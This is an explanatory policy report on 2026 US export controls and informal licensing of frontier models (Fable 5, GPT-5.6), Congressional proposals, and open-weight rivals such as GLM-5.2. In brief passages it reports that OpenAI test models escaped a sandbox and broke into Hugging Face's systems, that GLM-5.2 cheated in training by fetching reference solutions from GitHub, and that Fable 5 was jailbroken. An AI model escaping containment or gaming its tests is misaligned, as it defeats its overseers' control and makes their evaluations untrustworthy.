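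A Fable 5 user types a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the weights, the model's design or its source code. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release.

Ordinary cloud software works the same way, since a customer abroad uses a program on an American server and never receives a copy. BIS has treated this as a service outside the EAR. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies across the industry have relied on them, and BIS still has them on its website. BIS can change its position, but a private letter to one company is an odd way to reverse one that a whole industry depends on.

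The House has also acted as if BIS lacks this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The bill was still pending in June. This is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes act only to remove doubt about existing law.

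The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the human-readable source code. A Fable 5 user receives less than object code, because the program stays on the server. This comparison helps Anthropic only with users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad still transmits an item out of the country.

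BIS also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, so a user who might someday extract technology from a model has not yet received it.

The legal question is different for staff who can see or copy the weights. Both Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review regard the weights as technology, so giving a foreign Anthropic researcher direct access to them probably is a deemed export. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest where it covered Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein adds that restricting their access could be counterproductive, because the company might need those researchers to fix the problem that worried the government.

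### The government's best case

The Commerce Department did not answer questions about its authority, according to the Miami Herald, so outside lawyers have had to work out what it might argue.

Harvard Law Review expects the government to argue from distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing with its models. On this argument, access transfers something valuable if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, even though no single answer reveals the weights. Harvard Law Review replies that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not treat object code as a release merely because someone could reverse-engineer it with great effort.

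That reply may be a little hasty, since Anthropic says distillation is already happening. But the argument would justify limiting bulk queries far more easily than banning someone who wants help with a spreadsheet.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the government would have a better argument if it focused on the model's answers instead of the model itself. The EAR treat information as technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, and they cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps a user build or operate such software could therefore be controlled technology, and the user has clearly received it. Just Security has also published an argument that current frontier models can probably generate information that the EAR and the separate rules on military technology already control.

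This theory avoids the problem of release, but it covers only some answers, because most have nothing to do with controlled items. The letter named the two models but did not specify a kind of answer or identify the controlled items that the models would help anyone make or use.

Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak. A total ban is hard to defend if the jailbreak unlocked only what other models already offered, but a short ban while Anthropic fixed the problem looks more reasonable if the jailbreak unlocked Mythos's special abilities.

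Another provision of Part 734 requires a software key that lets a customer use a program to have the same authorisation as the program itself. This might help the government, because a login for an AI service does a similar job. But the provision covers licence keys for software that is itself an export, and Anthropic's customers never receive the model.

Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, so American law can apply to a service that runs on a server in the United States. However, sanctions are based on a different statute from export controls, and the Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can use the broader terms of sanctions.

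Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both have doubts about the legal framework. Rozenshtein calls it "facially plausible" but finds it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, and Harvard Law Review calls the framework "novel and uncertain". Under the published rules, the government has a good case for controlling the weights, an arguable one for controlling dangerous answers, and a weak one for controlling all use.

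### A French engineer in Boston

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the deemed-export rule does not apply to permanent residents or people with certain protected status. A French engineer who works in Boston on a temporary visa and has neither status is therefore a foreign person.

While the June order is in force, the engineer asks Fable 5, running on an American server, to find a bug in some code. Neither the prompt nor the answer leaves the country, so only the deemed-export rule could apply. If the answer releases technology, Anthropic has made an export to France and needs a licence. Under BIS's earlier position on cloud software, Anthropic has released nothing and needs no licence, but the letter assumed the opposite. On Rozenshtein's theory, the result depends on what the answer contains. A corrected line in a payroll program would not require a licence,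 but working attack code might.

If the engineer sends the same prompt from Paris, the answer crosses the border. But the letter controlled the export of the models, and the model still has not crossed the border.

Suppose the engineer, back in Boston, downloads the weights of Kimi K2.7, the Chinese open-weight model that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. The engineer can now study the whole model, alter it and carry it to Paris on a drive. This transfers far more technology than any single answer could, but nobody needs a licence for it because the weights are already public. The same would be true of the open-weight models that OpenAI published in 2025.

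### Why published weights are largely exempt

The exemption comes from 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*), which excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules in 2016, one commenter called this a "loophole" and another warned of deliberate abuse, but the agency's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* confirmed that published material was exempt.

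Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might use the exemption too, since it covers widely disseminated software. This seems doubtful because Anthropic had made Fable 5's answers widely available but had never given the public the model itself.

The exemption may not cover open-weight models that come with conditions, such as Meta's Llama, because the government could argue that those conditions restrict dissemination. BIS said in 2016 that ordinary copyright protection does not count as such a restriction.

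Weights are also not public until their developer posts them, so BIS could try to stop an American company by sending it a letter, but only before then. In 2016, one commenter complained that the definition seemed to free controlled technology from control once it was published, and BIS did not change the definition in response.

An export rule is even harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts weights from China. To keep American companies from using such a model, the government would need other powers, such as those over imports or purchases. The White House's voluntary review framework apparently also leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*.

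#### The encryption precedent

The government faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when opponents challenged its export restrictions on strong encryption software in court. Policy strategist Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the debates after those lawsuits established that the government can control intangible code.

Part 734 still makes some odd distinctions for encryption. It exempts a printed book of encryption source code but not the same code on a disk. Putting controlled encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions. Publicly available encryption source code is exempt from control only if it meets extra conditions.

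BIS can keep published software under export controls by writing a rule, as it has for encryption and for files that let a machine make a gun. The exemption for open weights is therefore partly a policy choice that a later rule could narrow. For encryption, the government also specified when making software available online is an export. It has no equivalent rule for using an AI model over the internet, which makes it harder to argue that the ordinary definition of an export already covers such use.

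#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not restrict open weights because of the general exemption for published material, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. It also did not restrict models that others built from open weights, with some exceptions.

Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025) describes an exemption that applied to any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, no matter how much computing its developer had used to train it. Each release of a more powerful open-weight model would therefore have raised the threshold for controlling closed models.

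Hoefer distinguishes two approaches to control, which helps explain this. Under an incremental-risk approach, a government restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, while under a capability-based approach it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The Diffusion Rule took the incremental-risk approach, and Anthropic reasoned the same way when it compared Fable 5 with Kimi K2.7. Hoefer finds the capability-based view partly persuasive, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

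The 2025 rule might well have covered Fable 5 as a frontier closed model. But the rule controlled only weights, so foreign customers could have kept using Fable 5 through Anthropic's service.

Commerce never formally rescinded the rule but still does not enforce it. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the administration was declining to enforce the existing controls on models while introducing new ones by letter.

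### Challenges in Congress and in court

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for a reply by 26 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), focused on the weak points in the legal theory. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, and whether the department had followed the public process in § 4817 (they cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirement exists). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and what would persuade the department to lift the rule.

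Kessler said at the July hearing that such letters need no review across departments. According to S&P Global, he meant the formal sign-off by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. He may well be right about § 744.22, which contains no such requirement. But his statement doesn't resolve the question about § 4817, under which the departments must first identify the technology together. If they had not done so, the letter depends on § 744.22 alone. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy in private letters to single companies instead of in rules that apply to everyone.

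Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. The government could have replied that the order left Legion's American staff free to use the model, and that Anthropic had chosen to switch it off for everyone.

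No judge ruled on these arguments. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The government has not given up its theory. Lutnick's partial exemption of 26 June covered exports "including deemed exports", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Fox Business reported that he used similar words when he withdrew the controls. He did not concede either time that Anthropic had never needed a licence.

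The withdrawal letter sets no criteria for bringing back the controls and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm, which sells advice on such matters, tells companies to write contracts that cover the government suddenly shutting off a model, and to make sure they can switch to another.

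## Government approval of GPT-5.6 customers

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced three new models, which very few people could use. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The government had not issued an order this time. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

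### The preview

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or the launch to be limited to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

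On Wednesday 24 June Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman told staff about the limited preview the same day. In a memo on Thursday, reported by The Information, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

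OpenAI sent the government a list of customer names and got feedback on it. Its executives said they could not share how the White House was judging the names, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. They planned to add more customers the following week, including some outside the United States. AP (2026) reported on launch day that OpenAI had not named any of the first 20 or so customers.

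The limits covered the whole GPT-5.6 family. Sol, the strongest model, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Terra cost half as much as Sol, and OpenAI said it performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half that model's price. Luna, the smallest, cost $1 for input and $6 for output. The request therefore also delayed two cheaper closed models while customers were comparing the costs of closed and open models.

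CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead (*Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). Late that night, OpenAI announced that it would release all three models to the public on Thursday 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* gives no example of a change, so it is hard to judge how much safer the models became in those two weeks.

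### A request instead of an order

| | The June 12 order to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A licence requirement, with penalties | None |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Whom it kept out | All foreign nationals | Everyone except the approved customers |
| Effect on customers | Anthropic switched off two models for everyone | Most waited 13 days for new models |
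| How it ended | The Commerce Department withdrew the order, with conditions | OpenAI released the models after more tests |

OpenAI's customers did not lose a released model that they had built products on, but some early testers may have had their access to GPT-5.6 interrupted. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote on X that he missed the model badly "when we lost access to 5.6". He did not say why access ended, and companies often end early trials before a launch, so the loss may have been unrelated to the government.

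The request was stricter than the order in that OpenAI's preview excluded American companies that were not on the list, while the order had legally restricted only foreign nationals. A company left off the list would also have found it harder to go to court than Legion LegalTech, because it would have had no government order to challenge.

The direct harm to customers was therefore smaller than in Anthropic's case, but the request made switching from one American developer to another look like weaker protection against such restrictions. Until late June, a cautious buyer could blame the loss of Fable 5 on Anthropic's bad relations with the administration and switch to OpenAI. Then officials restricted OpenAI too, although it was on much better terms with them.

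### How voluntary it was

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. In its public announcement, it said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI was informing the government as a courtesy. But Altman described an approval process in his memo, as did OpenAI executives when they spoke to reporters. Roytburg and Nolan also reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. The memo is better evidence on this point than the announcement, because Altman was telling employees how the launch would work.

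The White House rejected this description. After Axios reported the go-ahead in July, an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the passage in the 2 June executive order that disclaims mandatory licensing.

Working with the government on the launch may well have been legally voluntary. No one has identified a rule that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Lutnick reportedly wanted the whole government to have approved the model, which is difficult to reconcile with a voluntary process. OpenAI also had to decide two weeks after the Commerce Department used an export-control letter against its main rival, and the department could have tried the same with GPT-5.6. WIRED concluded that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed "all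 that voluntary".

Cybersecurity Dive asked OpenAI why it had complied and got no reply. In its announcement, OpenAI called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected refusing to delay the wider release more than agreeing would. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it probably had to consider what had just happened to Anthropic.

OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. It said such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The day after the executive order, OpenAI had proposed that the most capable models should have to undergo federal evaluations before release, but that regulators should not decide whether a company could deploy them (CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*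 (2026)). The June arrangement was almost the opposite, since no law required the tests but officials had a say in who could use the model.

### The security case for a staged release

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards on any model that capable. OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many output tokens.

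OpenAI nevertheless found that Sol was below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for grading dangerous capabilities. Roughly, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, two heavily defended browser projects, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not combine them into a complete exploit on its own. In the system card, its safety report on the models, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical".

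These two assessments are compatible, since a model can match Mythos Preview on a benchmark and still fail to carry out a whole attack. OpenAI was also assessing its own model on its own scale, and it admitted that benchmarks could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools. It gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release, so it would probably have staged the launch to some extent without being asked. The government's request mainly added the approval of each customer and, judging by OpenAI's surprise, a much shorter customer list.

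A preview lets a developer find weak safeguards while it still knows who all the users are. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, but human testers may think of attacks that those searches missed. OpenAI also wanted to learn how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. These are good reasons to start small, and a two-week delay is minor if the preview uncovers a serious problem.

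A staged release can also give defenders a head start, which is why security teams were eager for Mythos, as Kahn noted in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (2026). The GPT-5.6 preview was poorly suited to this purpose because OpenAI began with around 20 companies and hoped to finish within weeks, too soon for most defenders to fix much. Anthropic, by comparison, had shared Mythos Preview with some 200 organisations by June.

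Restrictions on customers also do not affect what a model does before its release. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

### An improvised licensing regime

Critics of the government's approach mostly accepted that such models could be dangerous, but objected that officials were controlling releases without rules. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that officials were deciding "company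 by company" who got the newest model, with no law, process or oversight.

Iwry's version fits the order to Anthropic better than the request to OpenAI, because officials did not use any legal power to make the request. That arguably strengthens Ball's point. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually learn what the law requires and contest a refusal. OpenAI's customers had no published criteria to meet and no appeal if the government objected to them, and the government could deny that it was licensing anything.

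Roytburg and Nolan also report a concern that officials could use an informal system to favour some companies over others. The different treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI could reflect such favouritism, or it could reflect timing, since Fable 5 was already public when Amazon reported the jailbreak, whereas officials could still ask OpenAI to wait. Nothing published shows which explanation is right, which is a drawback of making these decisions in private.

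Companies in this position also have a reason to please the government in other ways. Kahn cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, with other leading developers making similar contributions. Altman has defended public ownership as a way to share the gains from AI. There is no evidence that OpenAI offered the stake in return for permission to release GPT-5.6, but Kahn thinks it is no coincidence that such a deal could improve relations with the administration.

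By early July officials were working with the leading developers on explicit, voluntary cybersecurity standards, according to the same Kahn article. A developer that met those standards could reasonably expect the government not to object to a release. This would answer part of the criticism if companies knew the standards in advance.

### Government review after July

The White House decided not to publish its finished review framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The executive order required secrecy only for the test of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage. A White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we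 are going to broadcast them to everyone".

People briefed on the framework described its main terms to Axios, which published them in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
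- During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the government take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

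Companies can now plan for a review, which OpenAI could not do properly in June. But customers still cannot find out when the government might object to a model they intend to use. Because open models are excluded, any delay affects only closed ones, which gives open-weight developers a small but lasting advantage in predictability.

The framework may also change who reviews models. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but the executive order gives it no role, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm analysis, points out that the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

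#### GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2

The administration reviewed OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Altman confirmed this the day before the model's release on 3 September and said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). Axios did not report how long the review took or what it found.

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the company itself had slowed the release to add safety tests. OpenAI first released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

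OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, but Astra was due to reach ordinary customers within days, while they had waited almost two weeks for GPT-5.6. One plausible reason is that the government tested Astra before its launch instead of after the launch had begun. Officials may also have been satisfied that OpenAI was withholding the riskiest abilities. Nothing in Axios' accounts suggests that the government approved Astra's customers one by one.

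Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all users on 9 November. Organisations that want Mythos 5.2 apply through Anthropic's own verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In June, Lutnick had controlled the list of organisations that could have Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the US government reviewed the 5.2 models before release. The June settlement committed Anthropic to giving the government early access to some new models, so a review is likely if Anthropic thought the 5.2 models qualified.

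Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. Pre-release testing is voluntary in both the UK and the US, but a developer that refuses the US government has to take American export controls into account.

### Proposals in Congress

Altman told Axios in September that he had expected Congress to set up a "basic framework" for advanced AI after he first testified there in 2023. By 4 December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

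The revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would turn the informal licensing that critics complained about into a formal system. This would address Ball's objection to the lack of rules, but it would conflict with OpenAI's view that regulators should stop short of deciding whether a model can be deployed.

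The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, developers and their customers would have to deal with the government case by case until well into 2028.

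## GLM-5.2 and the open models released the same week

While officials were deciding who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, other developers were publishing models that anyone could download. Press reports most often named GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, as the model that benefited from the restrictions. The Information reported that developers who had built apps on Fable 5 felt burned and were taking more interest in open models, but it also gave lower cost as a reason. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after the June 12 order, so the model's success could reflect the order, its price, its quality or a mixture of these.

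### Zhipu's two-step release

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in 2019, according to Labellerr's *GLM-5.2 Just Beat GPT-5.5 at a Sixth of the Cost*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that the US government has blacklisted Zhipu and that the company purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. If so, American chip controls did not stop Zhipu from building a model at this level.

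Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on Saturday 13 June. It published no benchmark results that day and promised the weights and a standalone API for the following week (Codersera, *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*, 2026). The weights came out on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). For its first three days, GLM-5.2 was in practice a closed model, and customers worried about a sudden cut-off would have depended on Zhipu just as Fable 5's users had depended on Anthropic.

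The MIT licence on GLM-5.2's weights lets anyone use, alter and sell the model with almost no conditions. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists 753 billion parameters, while the company's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion, of which about 40 billion are active for any one token. The model reads only text and can take in a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words, five times as much as its predecessor, GLM-5.1.

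### Performance and price beside the closed models

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Three of them, which make up half the score, cover agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The others cover areas such as scientific reasoning and factual knowledge. The index scores and costs per task below come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) and from the results for the closed models that it published the same day (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable 5's coding scores come from Anthropic's system card, as reported by R&amp;D World (2026). GLM-5.2's coding scores are Zhipu's own figures, except those on FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, which outside companies ran.

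| | GLM-5.2 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | 51 | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing problems in real software projects) | 62.1 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 82.7 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| FrontierSWE (open-ended projects lasting hours) | 74.4 | – | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long projects, such as building a compiler) | 13.0 | – | 26.0 | 12.0 |
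| Price per million tokens, input / output | $1.40 / $4.40 | $10 / $50 | $5 / $25 | $5 / $30 |
| Average cost per index task | $0.46 | $3.25 | $1.78 | $0.99 |

GLM-5.2 scored seven points above the next best open-weight models on the index but below all three closed models. Since Fable 5's customers could still use Opus 4.8, anyone who moved to GLM-5.2 presumably cared more about price or about who controlled access.

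The gap was small on some kinds of work. People who compared web pages built by different models on Code Arena ranked GLM-5.2 second to Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 by 34.3% to 30.7% on PostTrainBench, where an agent tries to improve several small language models using one powerful chip. But it scored half as much as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, and 46.2 against GPT-5.5's 70 on DeepSWE, another coding test.

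Differences of a few points mean little, because a score also depends on the harness, the software through which a model runs commands and edits files. *How Claude Fable 5 stacks up against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.8 rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic changed harness. Zhipu's model card lists 85 for Opus 4.8 with the harness that Anthropic had dropped. Fable 5's score on the same test also understates its ability, because it hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of trials. Mythos 5, which has identical weights, scored 88.0. So GLM-5.2 came close to Fable 5 on this test partly because of Anthropic's safeguards.

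Another reason to prefer outside tests to Zhipu's own is that GLM-5.2 cheated on coding tasks during training more often than GLM-5.1 had, according to DeepLearning.AI. For example, it fetched reference solutions from GitHub. Zhipu added a filter to block this and cut off internet access in some of its benchmark runs. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and still ranked GLM-5.2 first among open-weight models, though it measured a Terminal-Bench score of 78%, slightly below the one Zhipu reported.

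GLM-5.2 was cheaper than GPT-5.5, but by less than the token prices suggest. Its output tokens cost about a seventh as much, yet an average index task cost almost half as much. GLM-5.2 produces long outputs, using 43,000 tokens per task compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, was far cheaper, at about five cents for each of the same tasks.

GLM-5.2 soon lost its cost advantage over closed models of similar capability. By 17 July its cost had fallen to $0.32 per task, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched its index score for $0.21, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A week earlier, GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model with that score. The government's request to OpenAI had delayed Luna's public release by up to 13 days, which may have helped GLM-5.2 regardless of whether users feared being cut off from US models.

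Zhipu announced a successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. It kept the same base model and changed only the later stages of training, according to SemiAnalysis.

### What it takes to run GLM-5.2

An AI chip works quickly only with data in its own memory, so running a model first requires enough memory to hold its parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 744 billion parameters take up about 1,490 gigabytes. Rounding them to 8 bits halves that and reduces accuracy only slightly.

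GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to produce each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because, as the cloud company Spheron explains, the set of parameters in use changes with each token and loading them from slower storage would take too long.

| Version | Memory for the weights | Suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 1,490 GB | more than one eight-chip server |
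| 8-bit | about 750 GB | eight Nvidia H200 chips (1,128 GB in total) |
| 4-bit | about 370 GB | four H200s or eight H100s |

vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of software for running models, treats the 8-bit version on eight H200s as the standard set-up. After loading the weights, these chips have roughly 370 GB left for the text the model is working on. Each long conversation takes up part of that space, and so does each additional user. To use the full million-token window, vLLM recommends eight of Nvidia's larger B200 chips, with 1,440 GB. Phala's *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026) describes another solution, which compresses most of the weights to 4 bits so that the full window fits on the H200s.

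Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* offers versions compressed to as little as about 1 bit per parameter, and its page listed about 480,000 downloads in one month. The smallest version is around 210 GB, 86% smaller than the original, but by Unsloth's own measure it keeps only about 76% accuracy. A version that fits on a workstation may still run too slowly to be useful. In *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5*, the user SlavikF reported about four tokens a second from a 3-bit version on a machine with a top consumer graphics card and 384 GB of ordinary memory. At that speed, one of Artificial Analysis' tasks, which average 43,000 tokens, would take three hours, compared with seven minutes at the 103 tokens a second that DeepLearning.AI lists for the model.

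Most businesses that want GLM-5.2 at a practical speed therefore need a server with eight data-centre chips, however little they use it. If a company rents the chips for $3 an hour each, the $24 it spends every hour would buy about 5.5 million output tokens at Zhipu's price, so the server would have to produce around 1,500 tokens a second, day and night, to break even. Hosts also charge for input, which lowers the break-even rate, but paying staff to run the server raises it. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out such hardware and would gain from more self-hosting, also says that self-hosting pays off only with high, steady use.

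Renting is cheaper for most customers because a host can share one server among many of them. The day after the weights came out, Willison found nine hosts offering GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models through one connection. Almost all of them charged the same price as Zhipu. Programmers could switch easily because GLM-5.2 worked with common coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Because they can choose among many hosts, customers who rent get much of the security of open weights without buying hardware. Self-hosting makes more sense for organisations that cannot let their data leave their premises.

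### Kimi K2.7-Code and North Mini Code

Two other developers released open-weight coding models that week. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) presented these models, along with GLM-5.2 and an April model from Xiaomi, as substitutes for Fable 5.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.7-Code on 12 June under a modified MIT licence. The model has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token, and is tuned for coding tasks that involve many files and steps. Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, a little less than Zhipu. It reported double-digit improvements over Kimi K2.6 with about 30% fewer reasoning tokens, but nobody outside the company had confirmed this when The New Stack wrote about the model. The download is about 595 GB, or less than five bits per parameter, so Moonshot distributes the model already compressed.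 Running it still requires a server with several data-centre chips.

The Canadian company Cohere released North Mini Code on 9 June. The model has 30 billion parameters, uses 3 billion at a time and runs on a single H100. Its Apache 2.0 licence is about as permissive as the MIT licence. Cohere aimed it at companies, such as banks, whose rules forbid sharing code with anyone else. It scored 27.6 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, compared with 65 for Fable 5 and 60 for GPT-5.5. A bank could use it to keep simpler coding work going on its own machines, but not to replace Fable 5.

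### Which releases came first

According to The New Stack, no developer built any of the four open models in response to the ban, and two of the releases were already under way when the order arrived. The article's headline contradicts this by saying that the models "responded" to the ban.

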